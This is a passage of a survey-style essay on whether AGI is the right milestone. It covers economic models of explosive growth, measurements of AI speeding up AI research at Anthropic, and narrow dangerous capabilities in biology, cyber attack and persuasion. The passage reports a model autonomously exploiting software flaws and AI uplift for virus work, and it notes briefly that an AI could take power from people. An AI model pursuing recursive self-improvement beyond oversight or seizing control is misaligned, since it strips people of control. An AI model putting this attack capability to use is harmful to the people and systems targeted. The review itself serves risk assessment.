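The answer depends heavily on e, and nobody knows its value for an economy in which most tasks cost nothing. One study that Jones and Tonetti cite puts the elasticity between capital and labour at 0.4 to 0.5, while another, on US manufacturing, found 0.7. At 0.7, automating half of all tasks would raise output tenfold. These estimates come from modest changes in prices, and substitution might be easier or harder after a much larger change. *GATE* (2025), Epoch AI's model of AI automation, uses a single constant for how human and AI work complement each other, but states that the real relationship is likely to be more complex and to change over time.

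### What explosive growth requires

Aghion, Jones and Jones, in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, distinguish two kinds of growth explosion. In the first, the growth rate rises without limit but is finite at any given time. In the second, output becomes infinite by some date, which is best interpreted as a sign that the model no longer applies to a real economy.

When e is below 1, they find that an explosion requires automating every task. If a constant fraction of the remaining human tasks is automated each year, growth can stay steady even as automation approaches 100%. In one of their simulations, growth settles at 2% a year and the owners of machines receive only about a third of all income. This happens because automated goods become cheap. Farming has likewise become far more productive while its share of the economy has shrunk towards zero. When e is exactly 1, no task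 is essential, and automating a large enough share of tasks in production and research can set off an explosion. In one example, automating half the tasks in each is sufficient if new ideas raise output strongly enough.

Trammell and Korinek's definition of transformative AI requires a kind of breadth, because machines must substitute for labour closely enough to drive growth without it. Machines can then build more machines, so output grows rapidly even if the technology doesn't improve. If the technology does improve, the growth rate also rises. For example, the number of robots might double one year and triple the next. In their account, the effects of automating research alone are less certain.

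They argue that new kinds of work will not keep human labor a bottleneck forever. People have a finite set of mental and physical abilities, and machines with all of them could also do any new job people might invent. This supports defining generality as the ability to learn.

People may still do some of the work. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) considers physical work that is hard to automate and necessary for growth. People may keep doing this work because automating it is very expensive when computing power is limited, but if computing power grows without limit, they will keep only the jobs that no amount of computing could do. Trammell and Korinek add that growth raises wages, so any machine that can be built at a finite cost will eventually be worth building. Jones and Tonetti think people will probably keep doing some jobs for decades, such as rewiring a renovated building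 or helping a patient with dementia through a confused night.

Jones and Tonetti simulate two futures, both with e = 0.3. If machines keep improving at their historical pace, growth reaches only 2.5% a year by 2075, and incomes in 2060 are 13% higher than if growth had stayed constant. If machines in every industry improve as fast as those in the computer industry, growth approaches 10% by 2040 and income becomes infinite before 2060. If 3% of tasks are never automated, income stays finite even at that pace, and growth eventually falls to 0.5% a year, the assumed rate at which people get better at their work.

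In the slower future, the growth rate is almost the same for the next 75 years whether or not those last tasks can be automated. Anyone relying on economic statistics to tell which case is true would find out much too late.

Bayesian Investor's *weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), a blog post about this work, predicts growth of at least 30% by 2040, compared with 13% in the fastest scenario of the version it discusses. The post attributes the difference to automation happening sooner than Jones is willing to imagine. Much of the disagreement is therefore about how fast AI will improve.

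*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) is the main challenge to the view that AI must be broad before it can transform the economy. In its simulation, AI takes over all software research but only 5% of work in other sectors, and a singularity follows within six years. Better technology speeds up research in other fields, and higher output pays for more research. According to World Commerce Review's *Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, this requires every dollar spent on running AI to ultimately return more than a dollar of output. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) contrasts the result with that of Jones and Tonetti, because the model allows for bottlenecks and still produces an explosion if task automation advances fast enough. In this model, explosive growth can therefore begin with narrow AI, but only if AI then takes on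 a wider range of work.

| Model | Ease of substitution | What explosive growth requires |
|---|---|---|
| Aghion and colleagues | e below 1 | Automation of every task |
| Aghion and colleagues | e equal to 1 | Automation of a large enough share of production and research |
| Trammell and Korinek | Machines readily replace labour | Continuing technical progress, and no fixed resource that holds growth back |
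| Jones and Tonetti | e = 0.3 | Rapidly improving machines, and no essential task that stays human for ever |
| Davidson and colleagues | Allows for bottlenecks | Feedback strong enough to overcome diminishing returns, and fast automation |

The Foundation for American Innovation's *the limits to explosive growth* objects that such forecasts depend on a "knife edge". Growth eventually settles down if each addition to the stock of machines yields slightly less than the one before, but output rises to infinity if each yields slightly more. This is a good reason to doubt that output would become infinite, but a weaker reason to expect ordinary growth. When Trammell and Korinek include land and other natural resources that earn 5% of income and cannot increase, growth no longer accelerates without limit, but full automation still raises its steady rate more than tenfold. They do not expect a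 hard physical limit soon, because humanity uses energy at less than one five-thousandth of the rate at which sunlight delivers it to the Earth's surface.

### Ordinary work and research

Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D* points out that the United States spends about 20 times as much on labour in general as on research labour. US labour productivity has grown by about 1.9% a year since 1988, and Epoch AI attributes only 0.4 percentage points of that to research and development. Most of the rest came from more capital per worker, better management, learning on the job and the spread of existing knowledge. Automating ordinary work would add to output directly, and the larger economy could then pay for more machines. Epoch AI thinks this might make growth at least ten times faster.

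Research also takes a wider range of skills than it seems to. Epoch AI looked at 14 tasks that a US occupational survey lists for medical scientists, and judged that abstract reasoning alone was enough for six. The others included preparing tissue samples and handling toxic materials safely. An AI that could do all 14 could probably do many less demanding jobs too, so Epoch AI expects large waves of automation before science speeds up dramatically.

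This argument is stronger evidence about where most of AI's value will arise than about whether automating research alone could transform the economy. The past figures measure what research achieved when it depended on scarce and expensive people. Epoch AI also accepts that a technology used only to automate research completely would probably add at least a few percentage points to annual growth, which would more than double the growth rate of a country that now grows at 2%.

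### Slow diffusion or drop-in workers

All these models describe what businesses do with AI, which may lag far behind what AI can do. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect the economic effects to take decades. They regard AI as a "normal technology" that will spread as electricity, computers and the internet did. Companies must first develop useful products, train their staff and reorganise their work, and governments must settle the rules. They conclude that AGI is not a milestone, because these obstacles would remain after a company announced it.

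Legal barriers can also be weak links, however capable or general the AI is. For example, an AI could not fully replace a medical researcher unless society let it run large experiments on people, which Narayanan and Kapoor think society should not and will not allow. GATE does not yet include such barriers, though its developers mention rules that might protect the work of lawyers and judges.

Slow diffusion would not stop AI from being transformative in Karnofsky's sense. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that annual growth during the industrial revolution averaged less than 3%, and that the period was remarkable because growth continued for decades. A tenfold rise in output over a century needs only 2.3% a year on top of the growth that would have happened anyway.

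The opposing view is that history is a poor guide to an AI that works like a person. Factory owners had to redesign their buildings to get the full benefit of electric motors, but a "drop-in" AI worker could read a company's documents, use its existing software, join its meetings and take instructions from a manager. Firms already know how to hire such a worker. 80,000 Hours' *How AI-driven feedback loops could make things very crazy, very fast* claims that a true AI worker would have very different effects from existing language models and could speed up social change by 10 or even 100 times. It says some of these effects could take five to twenty years. Trammell and Korinek compare the arrival of humanoid robots to immigration, which adds to the workforce without requiring a new kind of economy.

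Resembling a human worker speeds up an AI's adoption, which is a better reason than most to care about human-likeness. But the AI has to resemble a worker in nearly every part of the job. If it does 95% of an accountant's work and makes unpredictable mistakes in the rest, the firm must find those mistakes and rearrange everyone else's work around them. For this reason, Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that any AI agent will let companies skip careful testing and integration. When their essay came out in 2025, nobody had released a useful agent for booking travel, a task most people find trivial.

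Limited computing power would also slow the arrival of AI workers. Trammell and Korinek estimate that the Nvidia chips in use in early 2026 could run about 10 million virtual researchers if AI software became as capable and efficient as the human brain. That capacity has doubled about every ten months. If that continued, Nvidia's chips could run a billion such workers after about five and a half years, which is still much less than the decades that electricity took.

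### Adoption and economic effects so far

Counting the firms that use AI settles only part of this dispute. If the share rose by 5 percentage points a year, it would take twelve years to go from 20% to 80%. Adoption could be faster than that, because new technologies often spread more quickly after a slow start. But the projection may still overstate the economic effect, since a firm can count as a user whether AI drafts a few emails or runs a department.

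Economists also disagree about how much AI will add to output in the near term. Jones and Tonetti cite two estimates from 2024 of how much AI would raise annual productivity growth over the following decade. Daron Acemoglu estimated less than 0.1 percentage points, while Aghion and Bunel, who questioned some of his empirical choices, calculated 0.7 points. US private-sector productivity grew by about 1.2% a year from 1950 to 2023, so the higher estimate would be a large improvement and the lower one barely noticeable. Both estimates were made before the current generation of AI agents.

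Epoch AI observes that researchers have steadily automated the programming that most research requires, first with ready-made software libraries and then with language models, but that science has not sped up dramatically. Weak links would produce this pattern, because someone still has to choose the question, run the experiments and check the results. However, Epoch AI made this observation before the much stronger models of 2026.

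The revenue of AI companies is another imperfect sign. OpenAI's annualised revenue passed $20 billion in 2025, but that is less than 0.1% of US GDP, and customers may be paying for experiments that never raise their output. National statistics are of limited help here, partly because they miss some of the value AI creates. Epoch AI calculated in August that they understate US growth by about 0.3 percentage points because they leave out value from chip designers such as Nvidia.

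If OpenAI's revenue tripled every year from $20 billion, it would reach about $1.6 trillion in four years, which is more than 5% of US output in 2024. Growth that fast would make it very hard to defend the claim that AI needs decades to spread.

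## Automating AI research

Most businesses take years to adopt a new technology, but an AI company can use a new model in its own research as soon as the model is trained. If that model helps the company build a better one sooner, and the better one helps even more, a single ability could lead to many others. This makes AI research the leading candidate for a single ability that deserves more concern than generality or human-likeness.

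Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* defines "recursive self-improvement" as the end point of this process, when an AI system can design and develop its own successor without human help. Anthropic says that it has not reached this point and that reaching it is not inevitable. Well before then, AI might do enough of the work to speed up progress considerably.

### From automated science to recursive improvement

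Karnofsky's 2016 definition of transformative AI included an early version of this idea, AI scientists that he expected to accelerate research dramatically. In 2021 he named the idea PASTA, short for "process for automating scientific and technological advancement". He hoped the name would help people get away from arguments about AGI, because he thought something narrower could matter just as much.

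AI research differs from other sciences in that its product can do research. An AI that designs better AI might produce a system that is better at designing batteries, drugs and further AI.

Older accounts of an "intelligence explosion" imagined one machine rewriting its own code. Drexler thought automated research and development was a more direct path and did not require a general agent. Developers could use many specialised tools for the different steps of research, and the improvements would build up in the technology as a whole, not inside one machine. He also argued that a machine that could redesign itself would have to be good at AI research, and that developers could use the same skill in ordinary tools before anyone built such a machine.

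Current practice supports only part of Drexler's account. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging*, about 30,000 AI agents were doing research and engineering at any one time on Anthropic's most-used internal platform in August 2026. As Drexler expected, the improvement comes from a whole organisation of people and machines rather than from a single model rewriting itself. But the agents are built on general language models and are not a collection of specialised tools. Drexler also thought that human oversight need not slow the process down, whereas Anthropic has found that people cannot review code as fast as its models write it.

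### How the feedback loop works

1. A company trains a model and gives it to its own researchers.
2. The model takes over some of their work, such as writing code, running experiments and analysing results.
3. The company gets through more research in the same time, and finds better training methods or more efficient software.
4. It uses these discoveries to train the next model, which can do more of the work or do it faster.
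5. The company repeats the process with the new model.

The loop can weaken if people still have to do part of the work, which limits the gain in step 3, or if new discoveries become harder to make.

### The limit from unautomated work

If AI speeds up only part of a project, the rest determines how fast the whole can go:

Speed-up = 1 ÷ ((1 − f) + f ÷ k)

Here f is the share of the original working time that AI takes over, and k is how many times faster AI does that share. Suppose a research project takes 100 days, and AI does 80 days' worth of it ten times faster. The project then takes 8 + 20 = 28 days, so it goes about 3.6 times as fast. If AI did its share instantly, the project would still take 20 days, and the speed-up would be 5.

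| Share automated | AI 10 times faster | AI 100 times faster | AI infinitely fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 80% | 3.6 | 4.8 | 5 |
| 95% | 6.9 | 16.8 | 20 |
| 99% | 9.2 | 50.3 | 100 |

When only some parts of research speed up, the slower parts limit overall progress, which computer engineers call Amdahl's law. Building a house has the same limit, because faster bricklaying does not speed up the plumbing. Anthropic, for example, has a shortage of human code reviewers, and its staff produce more new ideas and tools than the company has the capacity to pursue.

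Computing power is another constraint, because an experiment that needs thousands of chips for a week takes a week no matter how quickly an AI wrote the code. AI Snake Oil adds that collecting data from people and the real world is slow, and that researchers tend to crowd around popular ideas and ignore the ones that would lead to breakthroughs. Faster work would not change that tendency, and might only produce more papers on the popular ideas.

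The formula assumes that nothing can make up for the slow part. In practice, a lab with plenty of clever labour might plan its experiments better and need fewer chips. Estimates of how far this can go differ widely. Anthropic thought that doubling its overall progress would require a staff productivity gain roughly ten times larger than the one it observed. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* questions this estimate. Its author expects a fortyfold acceleration of labour to do much more than double progress, and guesses that about a fivefold acceleration would be enough to double it.

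Two different rules fit the guess that a fivefold gain in labour would double the rate of progress. Under the speed-up formula, this happens if labour accounts for 62.5% of the time, and no further gain could raise progress above 2.7 times its old rate. Progress might instead rise in proportion to labour to the power 0.43, which has no ceiling. A hundredfold gain in labour would then multiply progress by 7, compared with 2.6 under the formula. Today's gains are too modest to help much in telling which rule is right.

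### The limit from diminishing returns

Even complete automation would not guarantee that progress kept accelerating, because researchers tend to make the easiest discoveries first. Suppose a company measures its progress in doublings of what its AI can do with a fixed amount of computing power. Let d be how much more research each doubling takes than the one before, and let g be the factor by which each doubling speeds up research. Then:

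Time for the next doubling = time for the last doubling × d ÷ g

Each round of improvement speeds up the next only if g, the factor by which each doubling speeds up research, is greater than d, the factor by which the research needed for the next doubling grows. Suppose the first doubling takes twelve months and g is 2. If d is 1.5, the second doubling takes nine months, the third less than seven and the fourth about five. If d is 2, every doubling takes twelve months, and progress is fast but does not accelerate. If d is 3, the second doubling takes eighteen months and the third twenty-seven, even though AI is doing all the work.

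If the rule in the accelerating case held forever, infinitely many doublings would occur within four years. The rule must therefore break down when the company reaches a limit on chips, data or software efficiency.

Unautomated work makes acceleration harder because it reduces g. If AI does 80% of the research, doubling its speed from ten to twenty times a person's makes the research as a whole only 17% faster. With g at 1.17 and d at 1.5, if one doubling took twelve months, the next would take more than fifteen. The loop can keep accelerating only if new models also automate more of the remaining work.

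### How much research AI already does

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* introduced an "R&D Automation Index" in September 2026. The index uses a scale from Epoch AI, from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where AI works with no human involvement. At AL3, AI can do large parts of a task under close direction. At AL4, which Anthropic calls "leads", it can complete most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises.

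Claude led less than 1% of Anthropic's AI research and development in February and 26% in August. AI led or collaborated on more than 90% of the work, but did none of it fully autonomously. Anthropic drew these figures from Slack messages and other internal records, and used its own models to rate the work. According to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*, the company acknowledges that there is no standard method for such measurements and that having AI judge AI-generated work is risky.

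The word "leads" suggests more independence than the definition requires, since a person still sets the task. The 26% figure is also a poor guide to how much Claude speeds up research. If the index measured working time, and Claude did its 26% instantly while everything else stayed the same, research would go only 1.35 times as fast. Moderate help with nearly all the work would speed research up more, since doubling the speed of 90% of it would make research 1.8 times as fast.

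Anthropic has published several other measures, and an outside group has added its own. Their results range from 1.9 to 12:

| Measure | Gain | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Code merged per engineer per day, spring 2026 compared with 2024 | 8 times | Counts lines of code, whatever their value |
| Research staff's estimates of their own output, March 2026 | About 4 times | 130 people's guesses about work without AI |
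| Staff's estimates, October 2026 | About 12 times | Informal polls on Slack |
| Rate at which models improve on benchmarks, since October 2025 | 1.9 times | Covers mainly tasks whose answers are easy to check |

Anthropic thinks the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the productivity gain, and that the true gain in March was somewhat below fourfold. The last measure is the most relevant because it concerns how fast the models improve rather than how much work their developers do.

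### METR's outside assessment

That measure comes from METR, a Berkeley nonprofit that tests advanced AI models. It spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic's data, including results for unreleased models, and published its findings in November 2026. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), a Spanish-language news report, METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR thought the figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times as fast.

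METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration, and tentatively attributed about 80% of it to the use of AI. Researchers still used the models mostly as assistants. This is good evidence that AI can noticeably speed up AI research long before it can do the research alone.

The size of the effect is much less certain. Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, and fell to 1.4 when METR included models from other companies. The earlier pace may also have been unusually slow, which would exaggerate the change. But 1.9 is the average since October 2025, so the current speed could be higher if AI's contribution has grown.

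Outsiders cannot check much of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), arguing that a precise account of what drives the acceleration would help other developers go faster. His reason is plausible, but the redactions also suit Anthropic's commercial interests, and they mean the public must take the most important evidence on trust.

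Anthropic's own public report in August had given a lower estimate, putting the acceleration at less than double, according to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026). In the private version, which METR read, Anthropic gave a central estimate just below 2 and considered it plausible that the true figure was higher than 2. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators. The difference between 1.97 and 2 has no scientific importance, but it can matter a great deal when a company has tied a safety commitment to the larger number. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risks from Anthropic's July models were low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

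If AI tools made research twice as fast and then stopped getting more useful, progress would continue at the new speed without accelerating further, so a doubling of pace is not yet evidence of a self-sustaining loop. To identify such a loop, researchers would need to know whether each new model speeds up research more than its growing difficulty slows it down. METR saw no sign of a bottleneck that would prevent further progress over the next twelve months, but it had changed its mind about possible bottlenecks several times and had little confidence in this conclusion.

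The blogger thezvi goes further than METR in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. Using what he calls a naive extrapolation, he calculates that full recursive self-improvement may be less than a year away. He notes that estimates of the acceleration had recently risen from at least 1.5 to about 1.7 and then 1.9. But the last increase came from adding unreleased models to the data, so it partly reflects better information about past acceleration. The extrapolation also relies on very few points and assumes that the remaining human work is no harder to automate than the work AI has already taken over.

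OpenAI has a more ambitious goal. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development* reports that OpenAI says it is making strong progress towards an AI researcher by March 2028. This is a plan, and OpenAI has an interest in investors believing it.

### The automated coder

Some forecasters avoid the vagueness of "AGI" by predicting steps in the automation of AI research. The AI Futures Project, the group behind the *AI 2027* scenario, uses the "automated coder", an AI that could replace the entire coding staff of a leading AI company. This milestone is more useful than AGI in one respect, because it describes a specific job whose automation would contribute directly to the feedback loop of AI improving AI. A company could also observe much of the change by tracking how much of its code AI writes.

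Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged in May 2026, up from a few per cent before February 2025. Engineers still directed and reviewed the work, so Claude was not an automated coder. Automating research would also take more than automating coding. If coding took half of a researcher's time and the other tasks took as long as before, even instant coding would only double the pace of research.

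Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, has examined what the eightfold rise in code implies. If coding had taken half the time on every project, and projects still needed the same mix of coding and other work, researchers freed from coding could complete twice as many projects and would write only twice as much code. An eightfold rise therefore needs another explanation. AI may have sped up the other work too, or coding may have taken more than half the time. People may also now write a lot of code that was not worth writing when it took longer. As an example of the last possibility, one reader of Kwa's post said his team could now test more product ideas but found good ones about as often as before.

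Waiting for complete automation of either coding or research would also be a mistake. In a May review, METR (2026) criticised Anthropic's argument about the risks of automated research for overlooking that AI might substantially accelerate research before it could do all of it. METR also found that Anthropic's staff survey was weak evidence because it was small and its questions were too coarse. The later assessment suggests that METR was right to worry about acceleration before full automation.

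### Whether AI research is a narrow ability

AI research is arguably narrow because much of it consists of programming and experiments with measurable results. Unlike an AI that took over medical research, an AI doing this work would not need to do physical tasks or deal with patients. Anthropic regularly asks its models to make the code that trains a small AI run faster. Claude Opus 4 averaged a threefold speed-up in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview reached about 52-fold in April 2026. A skilled researcher needs four to eight hours to reach fourfold. Anthropic cautions that the size of these gains depends heavily on how much the starting code can be improved, and that the gains do not represent speed-ups of real training runs. Still, AI has improved quickly at this task, which has a fixed goal.

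Anthropic also argues that great insights are rare in AI research, and that most progress comes from enlarging a system, seeing what breaks and fixing it. If choosing the direction is only 5% of the work, people could keep doing all of that part and research could still go up to twenty times faster. On this view, the loop needs AI that is excellent at execution, with a few people to steer it.

The opposing answer is that those few per cent contain the hard part. Researchers have to judge which problems matter, which results to trust and when to give up, which takes wide knowledge. In one of Anthropic's experiments, Claude agents worked on whether a weak AI model can supervise a stronger one. In about a week, two human researchers had closed 23% of the gap between the worst and best expected results. The agents closed 97% of it in 800 combined hours of work, with computing costs of about $18,000.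 They designed every experiment themselves, but people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, and the method did not transfer cleanly to full-scale models.

Anthropic tested judgement more directly at 129 moments when one of its researchers had taken a wrong turn. It gave Claude models the work up to that point and asked what to do next. Another Claude model, which could see how the session had ended, acted as judge and preferred Mythos Preview's suggestion to the researcher's choice 64% of the time. But at 127 other moments, when the researcher's choice had been strong, the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time. Claude can evidently improve on bad decisions, but this is far from having better judgement than the people it works with.

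McCandlish similarly summarised METR's view, writing that AI could not yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own. It is unclear whether judgement will remain a human advantage. Anthropic notes that models have acquired other abilities that once seemed out of reach, such as explaining jokes, but concedes that today's training methods may not produce good research judgement.

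Whether automating AI research requires general AI depends on how much of the work is automated. AI has already begun to speed up research through programming and experiments alone. Full recursive self-improvement would probably require much broader ability, and the systems now closest to it are general language models. Anthropic expects any AI that could fully automate AI research to have skills that transfer to the rest of science. Automated research could therefore matter before AGI arrives, and recursive self-improvement may well lead to AGI if it succeeds.

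AGI is a poor signal of recursive self-improvement. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that AI research can accelerate without limit, but they accept that they could be wrong and want early-warning systems for it. They point out in AI Snake Oil that definitions of AGI do not capture recursive self-improvement, since the world might have AGI and still be far from it, or the reverse. An AI could fall short of a definition of AGI because it cannot understand speech or remember last week's conversation, yet still double the speed of AI research. Another could do most office jobs adequately but produce no useful ideas for training better models.

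Research automation is harder for a government to observe than a benchmark score, because the evidence is in AI companies' private records. Tracking it would also miss AI that is dangerous in one field but useless for AI research, such as a model trained only on the genetic sequences of viruses.

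## Dangerous abilities in a single field

A model that had learned only the genetics of viruses could not speed up AI research, but it might help someone cause a pandemic. Transformer bases its case against the focus on AGI on dangers of this kind. The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. In some fields, including biology and computer security, expert skill can be enough to cause mass or irreversible harm.
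2. An AI can supply that skill in one field even if it is mediocre at everything else.
3. Such an AI could arrive before AGI.
4. Anyone who waits for AGI before taking precautions may therefore act too late.

People who disagree about AGI can all accept this argument, because even someone who expects AGI never to arrive has reason to worry about a model that is good at designing weapons. Transformer argues that many of these people ignore catastrophic risk because AGI has no agreed definition and sounds far away.

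The article compares a narrow but dangerous AI to a toddler with a gun. The comparison shows that harm doesn't require intelligence, but it makes the second premise look easier to satisfy than it is. A gun is ready to use, but someone who gets advice from a model may still have to find materials and do difficult practical work. Practical skill matters more in some fields than in others, so the premise needs checking field by field.

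Transformer concedes that one major risk, loss of control over AI, depends on AGI. Its argument therefore mainly covers harm that people do with AI. The concession may go too far, since an AI would not need every human ability to take power from people.

### Biology

Specialised biological models learn from data on genes or proteins, and can predict or design molecules. An analysis cited by *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) counted 1,107 AI-enabled biological tools in 76 countries. It also found that developers released almost as many in 2023 and 2024 as in the previous four years combined. An official who watched only the few companies trying to build AGI would miss most of these tools.

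Models trained on biological sequences fit the single-field argument best. According to *A Blind Spot in Alignment* (2026), they can already design new proteins that work. The usual safety tests for general assistants would not detect a dangerous design, because assessing one takes specialised software that the tests lack.

Specialised models are hard to use without training, which limits who could misuse them, but general assistants may reduce the need for that training. *Agentic BAIM-LLM Evaluation (ABLE)* (Cai, Jeyapragasan and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 general models on protein-design work that had potential for misuse and required specialised software. Seven refused every request. The best of the others scored 0.92 out of 1 for planning the work, compared with an average of 0.55 for 11 human experts. The experts matched or beat every model at running the main design program. Only one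 model succeeded at least once at each of the eight steps, and multiplying its success rates gives about a 3% chance of getting all eight right in a row.

A general system here borrows a specialised skill, like the language model that downloads a chess engine. General models are also acquiring biological skills of their own. In *DRYLAB-Bench* (2026), every general model tested beat the average baseline on a high-risk design task without specialised tools. *ABC-Bench* (Liu, Nedungadi and colleagues, 2026) found that all eight general models tested outperformed the median human expert on three laboratory software tasks, though they did worst on the one with no published method.

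Most of this work takes place on a computer, but making a biological weapon requires physical work in a laboratory. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial of whether AI helps beginners with that physical work. In the trial, 153 people with little laboratory experience had eight weeks to attempt five tasks that together model how a laboratory produces a virus. All could use the internet, and 77 could also use the leading AI models of mid-2025 with the safety filters switched off.

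Four people with AI (5.2%) and five without it (6.6%) succeeded at the three core tasks, which was the main outcome. The AI group had a higher success rate on four of the five individual tasks and usually got further before failing. When the researchers later pooled the tasks, they estimated that AI made success at a typical task 1.4 times as likely, but the 95% interval ran from 0.74 to 2.62, so the effect could have been anything from a modest hindrance to a large benefit.

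The trial is some evidence against a very large effect, but weak evidence of no effect. So few people finished the core tasks that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, which suggests that beginners learn manual skills better by watching than by reading a chatbot's instructions. Hong and colleagues warn against treating the result as a worst case, partly because models have improved since. The trial also tested only beginners, while Transformer's main example is a malicious expert, who would be better at spotting a model's mistakes.

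Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK’s AISI finds* reports that the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) found non-experts were almost five times as likely to write a feasible protocol for recreating a virus with AI as with the internet alone. This seems to conflict with the trial, but both results could be right, since AI may help much more with writing a plan than with carrying it out.

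### Cyber attack

In computer security a model can do far more of the job itself, because both the work and the weapon are code. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* describes a simulated 32-step attack on a company network that would take a person an estimated 20 hours. In April 2026 Anthropic's Mythos Preview became the first model to complete the attack, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. It also succeeded 73% of the time on expert-level exercises, which no model could complete a year earlier.

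The next month, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* added results for a newer version of the same model. It completed the simulation in 6 of 10 attempts and a second simulation, which no earlier model had completed, in 3 of 10. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed the first simulation in 3 of 10 attempts.

AISI's simulated networks were small and had no active defenders. The models started with access to the network and were not penalized for setting off alarms. These results are strong evidence that AI can take over weakly defended systems, but AISI could not say whether it would succeed against well-defended ones.

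Anthropic also tested Mythos on real software. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) reports that the model found and exploited previously unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser. Anthropic engineers with no formal security training asked it to look overnight for a way to run code on someone else's computer, and had a complete, working attack the next morning. Unlike the beginners in the biology trial, they did not have to learn a manual skill to use its output.

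Outsiders cannot yet check most of these findings, because over 99% of the flaws were still unfixed when Anthropic published its account, and releasing the details would have helped attackers. But professional security contractors reviewed 198 of the model's reports by hand and agreed exactly with its severity rating in 89% of cases.

### Where Mythos's skill came from

Mythos is a general language model. Carlini and colleagues say that Anthropic did not explicitly train it to have these abilities, and that they followed from general improvements in code, reasoning and autonomy. Anthropic tested how often its models could turn known flaws in the Firefox browser into working attacks. Its previous leading model, Claude Opus 4.6, succeeded twice in several hundred attempts, while Mythos succeeded 181 times in the same experiment. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and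 colleagues, 2026) calls this skill a step-change and one of the main reasons Anthropic limited the model's release.

General progress can produce a jump like this if an attack requires many steps in a row. Suppose it takes ten steps and a model gets each one right 60% of the time. The whole attack then succeeds about 0.6% of the time. If the model improves to 95% on each step, the attack succeeds about 60% of the time. A developer who tracked only complete attacks would see the success rate rise about a hundredfold from almost nothing, even though the model's accuracy on each step had less than doubled.

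Other evidence fits Anthropic's account. Anthropic reports that Mythos improved greatly on Opus 4.6 across many benchmarks, so its gains were not limited to security. AISI had estimated a doubling time of 4.7 months for security tasks, close to the 4.2 months it calculated from METR's tests of general software engineering. GPT-5.5, from a different company, beat AISI's trend at around the same time as Mythos.

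None of this proves Anthropic's account, since outsiders have not seen the training data. The word "explicitly" also leaves open the possibility that the training taught the skill indirectly. Programmers routinely find and fix flaws, so a company that trains a model to program well may unintentionally teach it much of what an attacker needs. This makes Anthropic's account more plausible, but it also makes the skill a foreseeable result of the training. Carlini and colleagues note that the same improvements make Mythos better at repairing software, so a developer would find it hard to remove the dangerous skill and keep the useful one.

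### Persuasion

AI can now change people's minds more effectively than skilled humans can, at least in written conversation. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with ordinary people, elite competitive debaters and professional fundraisers in almost 19,000 conversations. The debaters chose the political issues, had about eight hours of paid preparation and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The debaters moved opinions by an average of 8.3 points on a 100-point scale, and AI moved them 4.6 points further.

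In another experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to charity. Compared with a neutral conversation, talking to a professional fundraiser raised the average donation by about 7p, and talking to Claude Opus 4.6 raised it by about 21p.

The AI's advantage came mainly from how much information it produced. Its replies averaged 294 words and appeared almost immediately, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When the researchers limited the AI to human speed and length, it did no better than debaters who had practised against it. Making more factual claims was associated with being more persuasive, whether or not the claims were true.

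All the AI systems in these experiments were general models instructed to persuade. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), an earlier study with 76,977 participants, found that developers can also build a specialised persuader. Adding a second model that picked the most persuasive of at least 12 possible replies increased a small open model's effect from about 6 points to 9, at least matching the August 2024 version of the far larger GPT-4o. A later version of GPT-4o, thought to be the same size but with different final training, was 3.5 points more persuasive than the August one. That is more than the roughly 3.2 points the researchers would expect from a hundredfold increase in training compute. Anyone using a model's size to judge how persuasive it is could therefore be badly wrong.

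The effects were large at first but mostly faded. In the 2026 study, AI's effect on political opinions dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9 after five to ten months, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. Neither AI nor the human persuaders had a detectable effect on a new donation decision after about four and a half months.

A campaign would also have to get people to talk to its AI. The conversations in the political experiments typically lasted 14 minutes, and the participants had signed up for a paid study. If one voter in ten had such a conversation and the lasting effect were 1.9 points, average opinion would move by about 0.2 points. That might matter in a very close vote, and a campaign could repeat the conversations, but a shift of that size is far from mass control of opinion.

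### Surveillance

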